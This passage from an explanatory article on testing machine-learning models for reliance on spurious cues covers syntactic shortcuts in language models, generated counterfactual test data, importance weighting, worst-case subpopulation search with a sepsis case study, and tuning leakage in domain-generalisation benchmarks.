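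To control the correlation, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, had its own sentence structure. They kept the wording vague, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", so it would not reveal the subject area. They wrote two versions by hand, had Claude Sonnet produce the rest, and checked and corrected the results.

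They then tested each fact with five kinds of prompt, once with the structure that belonged to its subject area in training and once with a structure from another area. These are the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Prompt | Own structure | Another area's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 22% | 27% |
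| Paraphrase with a different structure | 75% | 63% |

Each row rules out a different explanation. Antonyms did almost no harm, so the model wasn't relying on particular words. A borrowed structure lowered accuracy by about 40 points, so the model hadn't simply memorised that Paris goes with France. Larger models were no more robust, since accuracy with the training wording fell by 51 points in the smallest model and 54 in the largest. The nonsense question about Paris is not typical, though, because the models were right at most 27% of the time with random words.

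Because the wording is vague and the dataset has about two facts per subject, a sentence saying only that Paris is associated with something may have more than one true ending. In those cases, only the sentence's structure indicated which fact it was about, so it was reasonable for a model to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn a link between structure and subject area. It is weaker evidence that they would rely on structure over meaning when the meaning is clear.

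Shaib and colleagues also adapted the test to models whose exact training mix they couldn't see. They took questions from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks, and tried each one with many of the collection's templates. If a model answered correctly with a template, they counted that template as belonging to the question's area, and otherwise as foreign to it. They then replaced words with synonyms and compared the two groups. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with templates from the task's area and 48% with foreign ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

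These drops are hard to interpret because the sorting step alone produces some of them. After a few words of a question change, a model will probably repeat its earlier success or failure, whatever the reason for it. A fairer test would sort the templates with one set of questions and measure the drop with another. The samples also look small, since GPT-4o-mini's four scores with its own templates (100%, 50%, 25% and 88%) are all multiples of one eighth, rounded to the nearest percent. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models.

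### What generation can disturb

Generated examples can have wrong labels. A filter that looks for the word "dog" in a caption removes an empty landscape, but it would keep a corgi generated from a prompt for a dachshund. If such mistakes are more common for unusual pairings of breed and place, accuracy on those pairings falls even for a model that ignores the background. A tester can check for this by training a model on equal numbers of every combination. If that model also does badly on the unusual pairings, the problem is probably in the images.

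Automatic checks on text have similar limits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) built a test for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. The people who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a well-known dataset for the task, left strong cues in them. Every hypothesis containing "nobody is", for instance, is false. A small network that saw only the hypotheses reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

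Román Jaimes found the word pairs that best predicted each label and sampled examples containing them. The language model GPT-5 mini then changed a few words in each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. If the original hypothesis was false, the new premise made it true. The final test set has 468 originals and 468 rewrites, and "nobody is" now appears with a false hypothesis exactly 50% of the time. Two models had to approve every rewrite, but one of them was GPT-5 mini, so the approval was not fully independent. The test set was also checked manually.

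The rewriting also changed the balance of the classes. No rewrite was labelled "open", so that class shrank from a third of the examples to a sixth. Some cues survived as a result, because pairing a cue with a label half the time removes the cue only if that label makes up half of all examples. In SNLI, the pair "tall human" always appeared with the label "open". After the same rewriting, it would appear with "open" half the time, which is still three times the class's overall share.

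Because of the same asymmetry, any **trace of the generator** helps predict the label. If GPT-5 mini's premises have a recognisable style, a model can learn that premises in this style are never labelled "open". This matters most when developers train on such data as well as test on it. One precaution is to rewrite every example, including some whose label stays the same, so that generated text appears equally often under each label. Another is to train a model on only the part of the input that shouldn't determine the answer. Román Jaimes did this with the hypotheses, and accuracy fell to 49.3%. Each hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so such a model can never exceed 50%. This check therefore confirms that the pairs are well formed, but it can't detect a telltale style in the premises.

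An ordinarily trained network scored 81.6% on the new set, down from 89.4% on SNLI's own validation data. It got both members of a pair right only 63.5% of the time, which Román Jaimes interprets as a sign that it was often right for the wrong reasons. But a network with 81.6% accuracy would get both right at most 66.6% of the time if its errors on the two members were unrelated. Comparing accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the rewrites would measure reliance on the word pairs more directly.

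Generated tests can also be hard to reproduce. The same prompt gives different pictures each time, and a company may change or withdraw the generator. Publishing the generated files solves both problems, but the scores can still change. In the preprint by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B scored 37.9% on SpuriVerse's original photographs and 42.6% on the generated images, compared with 25.3% and 29.9% in the published version.

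### The dispute over generated test data

Yu and colleagues added suffixes to "the" and "and" in customer reviews. They decided against using a tool such as ChatGPT to write biased test data. They argue that data made this way are expensive and hard to reproduce across random seeds, because every seed and every agreement rate would need its own edited version.

This objection is strong when testers generate new data for every setting, but they don't have to. Yu and colleagues' test has 4,000 reviews. A language model could write two versions of each, one with each form of the cue, and those 8,000 texts would be enough for all five agreement rates. Spawrious already works this way, with a fixed set of images for each combination. The cost can also be modest. Yang and colleagues paid about $310 to generate 3,880 images.

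A better argument for inserted cues is that they leave the rest of the image unchanged, while two images generated from different descriptions differ in many ways besides the umbrella. Insertion is therefore usually the better choice for a tester who can train the model and wants to know exactly how much it relies on a cue.

Inserting a meaningless cue works only if the tester controls the training. A pretrained model's training data never paired "thexxxx" with bad reviews, so adding it to a test would show only whether odd spelling causes errors. The cues worth testing in such a model are ones it has already learned, like ski poles or scaffolding. These are difficult to add to a photograph by rule, so generating images is often the only practical way to get enough examples.

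The two approaches also work well in sequence. Janizek and colleagues use their automatic search only to suggest cues, then alter real medical images by hand to see whether the model's answer changes. Editing a real image or sentence keeps most of the original, although *Partition-Aware Unlearning* warns that imperfect edits add noise.

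## Reweighting existing test data to simulate a shift

A tester who already has examples of every combination of label and cue can simulate a new environment without editing or generating anything. Some examples simply count for more than others, so that the weighted data have the correlation the test needs. Each example's weight is

weight = its probability in the new environment / its probability in the old one

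The model's estimated accuracy in the new environment is then the total weight of the examples it gets right, divided by the total weight of all examples. Statisticians call the weight a *density ratio* and the method *importance weighting* or *importance sampling*. The method works for any score that is an average over individual examples. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) point out in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the tester needs only the model's loss on each example, not the model itself.

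Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples and an agreement rate of 90%, and the tester wants to know how the model would do at 10%. Each of the 9,000 aligned examples gets a weight of 10/90, or 1/9, and each of the 1,000 conflicting examples gets a weight of 90/10, or 9. The aligned examples now count as 1,000 and the conflicting ones as 9,000, so the weighted agreement rate is 10%.

The weighted accuracy is 0.1 × A + 0.9 × C, which matches the formula for a reversed test. With a single two-valued cue, weighting therefore gives no more information than scoring aligned and conflicting examples separately. It becomes useful when the cue depends on several other variables. For instance, doctors order a blood test partly because of a patient's age and symptoms, and there may be too few patients of each kind to score every group separately.

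### What the weights cost

After the reversal, 90% of the total weight rests on 1,000 examples, so the estimate is much less precise than the size of the test set suggests. A standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (9,000 × 1/81 + 1,000 × 81), or about 1,230. If the model's errors are about equally variable in both groups, the weighted estimate is as precise as an unweighted estimate from 1,230 new examples. For a model that is about 75% accurate, the standard error rises from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

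| Change in agreement rate | Weight of aligned examples | Weight of conflicting examples | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 0.78 | 3 | 6,920 |
| 90% to 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.11 | 9 | 1,230 |
| 99% to 50% | 0.51 | 50 | 400 |
| 99% to 1% | 0.01 | 99 | 100 |

If the agreement rate is 100%, the test is impossible because there are no conflicting examples to count more heavily, and the formula for their weight divides by zero. This is a failure of overlap, and the tester has to edit or generate the missing examples instead.

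Shifting several independent variables at once shrinks the effective sample size multiplicatively. Reversing two independent cues from 90% to 10% leaves an effective size of about 150, because only 100 of the 10,000 examples conflict on both. Shifting a continuous variable can reduce the effective size even more. If the variable follows a normal distribution and the tester moves its average by d standard deviations, the effective share of the data is e^(−d²), which is 37% for one standard deviation and 2% for two.

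Testers can routinely check the effective sample size. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares language models while controlling for differences in accuracy, reports it for 120 weighted comparisons. In the median comparison, the effective sample size was 90% of the actual sample size, and in 115 comparisons it was at least half. The lowest was 14%, slightly more than the 12% left after a 90-to-10 reversal.

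Testers often cap extreme weights, but a cap also changes the simulated environment. With a cap of 5 in the example above, the conflicting examples count as 5,000 and the aligned ones still count as 1,000. The effective size rises to about 1,430, but the agreement rate is 17% instead of 10%. A tester who caps weights should report the correlation in the capped data.

### When the tester has to estimate the weights

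In these examples, the tester chooses both agreement rates and can calculate the weights exactly. To imitate a particular new dataset, such as this month's customers, the tester has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones, then give large weights to the old examples it classifies as new.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (*Importance Sampling is All You Need*, 2025) did something similar for programming tasks. They turned each task description into a list of numbers, then fitted one probability model to the descriptions in an existing benchmark and another to those in a new one. They weighted scores on the old tasks by the ratio of the two probabilities, with extreme values capped. Across nine benchmarks and four sizes of CodeLlama, an older family of code-writing models, their predictions of code correctness on the new benchmark were off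 by 1.1% on average. They didn't have to write tests for the new tasks, which is the laborious part of building such a benchmark.

Good estimates of the weights are not enough if the tester has misunderstood what changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, they made less active users more common. In another, they simulated a software fault that replaces the listening records of a random half of the users with zeros. Recorded activity falls in both cases. They then reweighted older data to match the new records, estimated the model's F1 score and compared the estimate with the true score.

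When the users had really changed, weighting was off by 0.01 on average, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. Weighting was less accurate than assuming no change in the other two cases, with errors of 0.16 versus 0.09 for the software fault and 0.11 versus 0.06 for both problems at once.

The reason is that a zero meant something different after the fault. In the older data, users with zero activity had mostly stopped listening and were likely to leave. After the fault, many zeros belonged to active users. Weighting can only make the old zeros count for more, so it simulated a wave of departures that had not happened. Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing the fault in the older data and calculating weights only from variables the fault did not affect.

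### Searching for the worst subsample

So far the tester has had to name the new environment. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead search for the most damaging environment within limits that the tester sets. The tester begins by sorting the variables into three sets:

- Z, the immutable variables, whose distribution must stay the same.
- W, the mutable variables, whose distribution for any given value of Z may change.
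- V, all the other variables, which keep their relation to W and Z.

The probability of an example is then P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z), where the bar means "given". The shift replaces only P(W | Z) with a new distribution Q(W | Z), so the weight of an example is Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z). For instance, to study how hospitals order a blood test, the tester can let W be whether a doctor ordered it and Z be the patient's age, sex and disease. Doctors may then test more or fewer patients, but the distribution of age, sex and disease stays the same.

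Holding Z fixed changes which patients end up in the worst-case subset. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all of a diagnostic model's input features shift, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full dataset. That subset resembled a hospital with different patients, so the model's performance on it revealed little about the effect of test ordering. When they let only the test orders shift, the age distribution barely changed.

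The tester doesn't have to specify Q. Instead, the tester chooses a share s of the data, and the method looks for the subsample of that size on which the model does worst. (The paper writes this share as 1 − α.) The subsample may depend only on W and Z, and it must include the same share of every kind of patient that Z describes. In symbols, the worst-case loss is

R(s) = maximum over h of (1/s) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)]

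subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

E is the average over the data, and μ(W, Z) is the model's average loss on examples with given values of W and Z. The fraction of those examples that goes into the subsample is h(W, Z), which lies between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, the shortcut model was right on 95% of aligned examples and 45% of conflicting ones, and the agreement rate was 80%. Let W be the cue and Z the label, and suppose the model does equally well on both labels. The worst half of the data then consists of all the conflicting examples (20% of the data) and enough aligned examples to make up the other 30%. Its agreement rate is 60%, and the model's accuracy on it is 75%. The worst quarter has an agreement rate of 20% and an accuracy of 55%, the same as in the earlier shifted test. The worst fifth contains only conflicting examples, so accuracy is 45%.

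The choice of s also limits which correlations the search can reach. Examples in the subsample count 1/s times as much as before, so no weight can exceed 1/s. Reversing a correlation from 90% to 10% needs a weight of 9, so the subsample can be at most one ninth of the data. Removing the same correlation needs a weight of 5, or a subsample of at most one fifth, and going from 99% to 1% needs a subsample of at most about 1%. A worst-case search that stops at 20% of the data therefore does not test a 90-to-10 reversal.

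### Estimating the worst case

If the tester could see μ, the rest would be easy: within each group of patients who share a value of Z, keep the share s with the highest average loss. But the data contain only one loss per patient, not the average for patients like that one. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the average in four steps:

1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to fit a model that predicts the loss from W and Z. Call its prediction μ̂. Also fit a cut-off η̂, which depends on Z and which μ̂ exceeds for a share s of the examples with that Z.
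3. Set ĥ to 1 for examples in the held-back part whose predicted loss is above the cut-off, and to 0 for the rest.
4. Average the following quantity over all examples:

η̂ + (μ̂ − η̂)₊ / s + ĥ × (loss − μ̂) / s

The small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The last term corrects the predicted losses with the actual ones. If the cut-offs select exactly a share s of every group, the formula reduces to the average actual loss of the selected examples. When W takes only a few values, many examples have the same predicted loss, so the method adds a tiny amount of random noise to break ties.

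The correction is meant to keep the estimate accurate even when the machine-learning models in step 2 learn slowly, a property that statisticians call *debiasing*. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) say that the estimator is not debiased and that the proof contains important errors. If they are right, the published confidence intervals may be unreliable. This is probably less of a concern when W and Z are simple, as in the hospital study below, than when they contain many continuous variables.

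Li and colleagues offer their own estimator for the case in which the tester holds no variables fixed. They also suggest two ways to choose the size of the subsample. One is to use the size of the smallest group that matters. In data on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the data, so a tester who cares about all such groups could use 5%. The other is to set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subsample size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. A model whose loss stays acceptable down to 5% is more robust than one that fails at 40%.

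Evaluating small subsamples requires a lot of data because the estimate becomes less precise as s shrinks. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the estimate may also become too optimistic, because a model of the loss tends to smooth over large errors on rare patients. The search also can't cover situations that never occur in the data. For example, it can't use emergency department records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care.

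### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The model used 17 features based on vital signs, laboratory results and demographics, plus indicators of whether doctors had ordered the tests. They held back 10,000 patients for evaluation. They let the ordering of a lactate test shift and kept demographics and sepsis status fixed.

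A test order is a typical spurious cue. Doctors order the test when they suspect a patient is seriously ill, so the order itself predicts sepsis, whatever the result. How well it predicts sepsis depends on the hospital's testing habits.

The team then compared the estimates with results from a second hospital in the same network. Hospital B had data on 96,574 visits. Its patients were similar, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. In the worst subsamples from Hospital A, the ordering rate rose as the subsample shrank, reaching 23% when the subsample was 39% of the data. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for that 39% subsample, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

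This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of hospitals, and the method did not predict that the two figures would match. It predicts only that accuracy should be no lower than the worst case if nothing but test ordering changes. The higher rate of sepsis at Hospital B, 2.8%, could also account for a small drop in accuracy on its own. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for about 97.9% of patients at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B.

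The makeup of the worst subsamples is more informative than the match. As the subsamples got smaller, the correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened. The team had not set the method to weaken that correlation, so the search had identified what the model relied on without their specifying it. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. But even when the ordering rate doubled, accuracy fell only slightly, and they judged the model safe to use under a wide range of ordering habits.

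They also compared the model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, and with a "robust" version of the model, which they had trained on data weighted so that test orders were roughly unrelated to sepsis and demographics. The robust version's advantage over the original grew as the subsamples shrank and became statistically significant at 10% of the data and below. The original was more accurate than qSOFA at every subsample size, even though the team had picked the subsamples to be as hard as possible for it.

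In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) added a step that turns the worst subsample from a list of patients into a description a hospital can act on. They tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics, such as age and other illnesses. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They then trained a second model to describe the worst 10% with short rules, which produced 13 groups of patients. The group with the lowest AUC, 0.81, was the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

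An exhaustive search of the same data, limited to two characteristics at a time, returned 748 overlapping groups, too many for a doctor to review. The team's method returns a shorter list but is more likely to miss a bad group. In simulations in which the team planted one, their method found it 83% of the time and the exhaustive search 95%. An AUC also tends to be lower within a group of similarly ill patients, because they are harder to tell apart, so a low AUC doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

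### Shifting the log-odds within limits

Thams and colleagues give the tester more control over the new environment. They illustrate their method with a simulated hospital in which half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Test results are somewhat higher in sick patients, and a model predicts the disease from the result and whether the patient was tested.

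The method shifts the *log-odds* of a test, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that a patient gets one divided by the chance that the patient doesn't. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% and 27% have log-odds of about +1 and −1. The new log-odds are

log-odds of a test = −1 + δ₀ for healthy patients

log-odds of a test = 1 + δ₀ + δ₁ for sick patients

The parameter δ₀ changes the log-odds of testing for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for the sick. Using log-odds keeps the probabilities between 0 and 100%, however large the shift. If δ₀ is −1 and δ₁ is 0, doctors test 12% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. A sick patient without a test then gets a weight of 50/27, or about 1.9, and a sick patient with one gets 50/73, or about 0.7.

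The tester then limits the size of the shift and searches for the worst values within the limit. With many parameters, searching through weighted losses is slow and unreliable, because the loss can have several separate peaks and large weights make it noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a second-order approximation, which treats it as a quadratic function of the parameters:

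loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the list of all the parameters, g contains the slope of the loss for each one, and H describes how the slopes change. Both come from the existing data without any weights. When a single parameter shifts a yes-or-no variable W for everyone,

g = E[cov(loss, W | Z)]

H = E[cov(loss, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)]

where cov is the covariance. The slope is positive if patients with a test have higher losses than otherwise similar patients without one, because more testing then does harm. Standard algorithms can quickly find the highest point of a quadratic function within a given distance of zero, even with many parameters.

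The quadratic approximation is accurate only for modest shifts. An agreement rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. If the tester lowers the log-odds by 1, the true agreement rate is 76.8% and the approximation gives 77.4%. If the tester lowers them by 2, the true rate is 54.9% and the approximation gives 57.6%. Reversing the correlation to 10% agreement means lowering the log-odds by 4.4, and the approximation then gives an impossible rate of −19%.

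### An experiment with generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a network that classifies faces as male or female. So that they could check the estimates, they generated the faces with an image model that takes attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses as input. They wrote equations for how these attributes depend on age, sex and one another, then let the log-odds of eight attributes shift. The shifts had 31 parameters in all, and their squares could add up to at most 4.

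The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% before the shift. The team repeated the search on 100 test sets of 1,000 images each. The shifts found with the quadratic approximation lowered the true accuracy to 87.4% on average, and those found by searching through weighted losses lowered it to 88.9%. The quadratic approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14.

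In a typical run, the largest changes weakened the links between the attributes and sex. The share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, the share of younger men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%, and the share of younger women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier evidently used baldness and lipstick as cues. This shift hurt the classifier's performance more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

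The team then raised the limit. In this table, the first three accuracies are for the shift found with the quadratic approximation, and the last two are for the shift found by weighting:

| Limit | True accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Weighted estimate | True accuracy, weighting's shift | Weighted estimate, weighting's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
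| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable combination was to find the shift with the quadratic approximation and then evaluate it with weights, which was accurate to within about 2 points. When weighting was also used to find the shift, it predicted 13% accuracy when the true figure was about 60%. With 31 parameters to adjust, the search can put heavy weight on a few images that the classifier happened to get wrong, making the estimate far lower than the true accuracy under that shift. A tester can reduce this error by searching on one half of the data and scoring on the other.

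Even a limit on shift size that seems large may rule out reversing the cue's correlation with the label. Suppose a cue agrees with each label 90% of the time, and the tester allows a separate shift for each label, with a total length of 2. Within that limit, overall agreement can fall only to about 69%. Reversing the correlation to 10% agreement would take a length of about 6.2.

### Worst cases that describe absurd hospitals

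Thams and colleagues object that the worst subsample can describe a hospital that could never exist. In their simulated hospital, 27% of healthy patients get a test and 27% of sick patients don't. A search for the worst 20% of the data can select only these patients, producing a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The same thing can happen at any size below 27%, including sizes that seem moderate, such as 20%.

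The model's accuracy falls from 75% originally to 16% in that hospital. It treats the absence of a test as a sign of health, so it gets every sick patient wrong, and it misclassifies most healthy patients as sick because they have been tested. The 16% figure is correct, but a developer can learn almost nothing about real hospitals from it.

With explicit parameters, the tester can see which hospital the search has found and rule it out. Thams and colleagues recommend showing the worst case to people who know the field and tightening the limits until it is believable. They give an example with three rounds:

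| Limits | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, and overall testing falls by at most 20 points | Testing falls from 50% to 30% of patients | 69% |

The objection also affects how to read the sepsis study. Doctors at Hospital A ordered the test for only 11% of patients, so a worst subsample of about 10% could consist almost entirely of patients without sepsis who got the test. The robust model had a statistically significant advantage only on subsamples of that size or smaller. That advantage may therefore matter only for a hospital that tests nearly everyone.

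Tighter limits carry the opposite risk. Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be too optimistic if the limits exclude a change that really happens. For example, their final round allows only changes that affect healthy and sick patients alike, so it excludes a hospital that starts screening more healthy people. If doctors tested 54% of healthy patients instead of 27%, and still tested 73% of sick ones, accuracy would be about 65% according to the simulation's equations, lower than the supposed worst case of 69%.

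## Choosing models, repeating runs and scoring the results

Two teams can run the same stress test on the same method and reach opposite conclusions if they choose the method's settings in different ways. On the reversed version of Colored MNIST, where colour indicates the correct label in only 10% of images, IRM scores either 10% or 65%, depending on how its settings are chosen.

### Test leakage through tuning

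Every training method has settings that the developer must choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually train a model with each of many combinations of settings and keep the best one, a step called *model selection*. If they compare the candidates on the reversed environment, the score there no longer measures how the method copes with an unseen shift, because they used that shift to choose the model.

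Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They built DomainBed, a software package that runs many methods under the same conditions, and compared three ways to choose the settings:

1. Hold back some examples from every training environment, and pick the settings that do best on them.
2. Leave out one whole training environment at a time, score the model on the one left out, and pick the settings with the best average. Then retrain on all of the training environments.
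3. Pick the settings that do best on held-back examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle". They allow each method only 20 tries, and score only the final version of each model.

These are the accuracies on reversed Colored MNIST:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training examples | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
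| Left-out training environments | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Examples from the reversed environment | 30.0% | 37.4% | 65.2% |

Training data can't reveal the problem, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so holding out either one doesn't help.

The last row instead shows whether IRM can produce a model that ignores colour when the person picking the settings knows about the reversal. That is useful to know about a method, but a developer who doesn't know what will change can't expect to get 65%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept such results as long as researchers label them clearly and limit access to the test environment.

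Tuning on a milder shift leaks information about the final test in the same way. At 50% agreement, a model that relies on shape already outscores one that relies on colour, so tuning there will probably select much the same model as tuning at 10%. It is safer to tune on one cue and keep a different cue for the final test.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) openly tunes on the test environment, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that doing so is more realistic, since few developers would deploy a model without first trying it on a little data from the place where it will be used. This argument fits a hospital that has already labelled some of its own scans. But the hospital could also train on those scans, so the baseline should be ordinary training that includes them.

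Researchers can also leak information about the test into a method by designing it around what they know of the reversal. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found both kinds of leak in work on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. VQA-CP re-splits an existing dataset so that answers common in training for a given type of question are rare in the test, and vice versa. It has no validation set, and researchers used the test set to choose settings for almost all published methods.

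Teney and colleagues wrote some deliberately silly baselines to show how informative such scores were. One ignores the image, counts how often each answer occurs with each type of question in training, then answers at random, favouring the rare answers. On some question types, baselines of this sort beat the best published methods. Most papers had also checked performance on ordinary data, but only after retraining the model on a more balanced dataset, where favouring rare answers does less harm. Testing the same trained model on both distributions would have exposed this strategy.

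### Ordinary training as a baseline

DomainBed is best known for finding that no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. When they chose settings using held-back training examples, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

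Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

The DomainBed average is a poor measure of how well a method handles spurious correlations, though, because only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, is built around a controlled correlation. When settings were chosen on the test environment, IRM scored 12 points higher than ordinary training on Colored MNIST but about 2 points lower on average across the other six datasets, so the overall averages were almost equal (69.2% and 68.9%).

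Later comparisons have mostly found small or inconsistent gains from specialised methods. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 59.8% over four datasets, while eight specialised methods using the same network range from 51.1% to 61.9%. Ordinary training also reaches 61.9% with a different network, DeiT-S, so changing the network helped as much as the best of these methods.

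Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound. The best specialised method beat ordinary training by one point on sentiment analysis and by 8 points on detecting motor faults, so their description of the gains as marginal fits the first task but not the second. Rankings also differed between tasks, with the method MBCD coming first on kitchen videos with sound and last on motor faults.

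Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of shift but not others. They also found that picking the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. This selection rule needs only the ordinary labels, whereas most methods for this problem need cue labels in the validation data. It wouldn't work on Colored MNIST, where predicting from colour alone gets about 85% of each class right in validation, so worst-class accuracy would still favour models that rely on colour.

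A cleverer rule might find robust models without using the shifted data. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed one using test results from two datasets, then froze it and tried it on 14 test environments from two new datasets. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 combinations of settings that do best on held-back training examples, then picks the one with the highest average score minus standard deviation across left-out training environments.

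The frozen rule beat simple validation by only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. The settings it picked looked more robust on the training environments in all 14 cases but did better on the test environment in only five. The candidates may well include good models. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports many models that did well on shifted data but were not picked by validation on a held-out training environment.

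### Why one training run is not enough

Even with the settings fixed, chance affects the result. A random number generator sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the number that starts it is called the *seed*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may differ in how much they rely on a cue, and the seed can determine which one the developer gets.

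In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet, differing only in their random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about 11 points apart on these images.

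Another experiment looked at gender as a cue, using copies of BERT trained with different seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. Each model rated sentences about people in various occupations against sentences about a man or a woman, and the team measured how closely its ratings followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although they did about equally well on the ordinary similarity test.

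A comparison based on one run of each method can easily mislead. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.4 points. Running each method ten times reduces it to 1.1 points. Adding test images would barely reduce it, because a test of 50,000 images already has a standard error of at most 0.2 points.

Zaveri's results show the same instability. He trained models with each of the two choices of settings, using the same five seeds, and in 11 of the 14 test environments the seed determined which choice did better. Five seeds and 14 environments give 70 comparisons, but Zaveri treats only the environments as separate observations when calculating the interval. Training a model five times and testing it at one hospital improves the estimate for that hospital but not for hospitals in general.

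### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test, which need different data:

- A *stratified* test scores subgroups of an existing test set separately, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for collapsed lungs with and without tubes. It needs no new images, but the subgroups may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the cue.
- A *shifted* test measures average performance on a different distribution, such as pixelated photographs or reversed Colored MNIST. A low score identifies the cause only if the tester controlled what changed.
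- A *contrastive* test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes, as with the sentences about men and women. It gives the clearest evidence that the model uses the cue, but it doesn't by itself tell a developer how much accuracy a real shift would cost.

These kinds of test can be combined. For example, inserting a suffix into the same reviews at several agreement rates produces a shifted test made of contrastive pairs.

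### Paired environments

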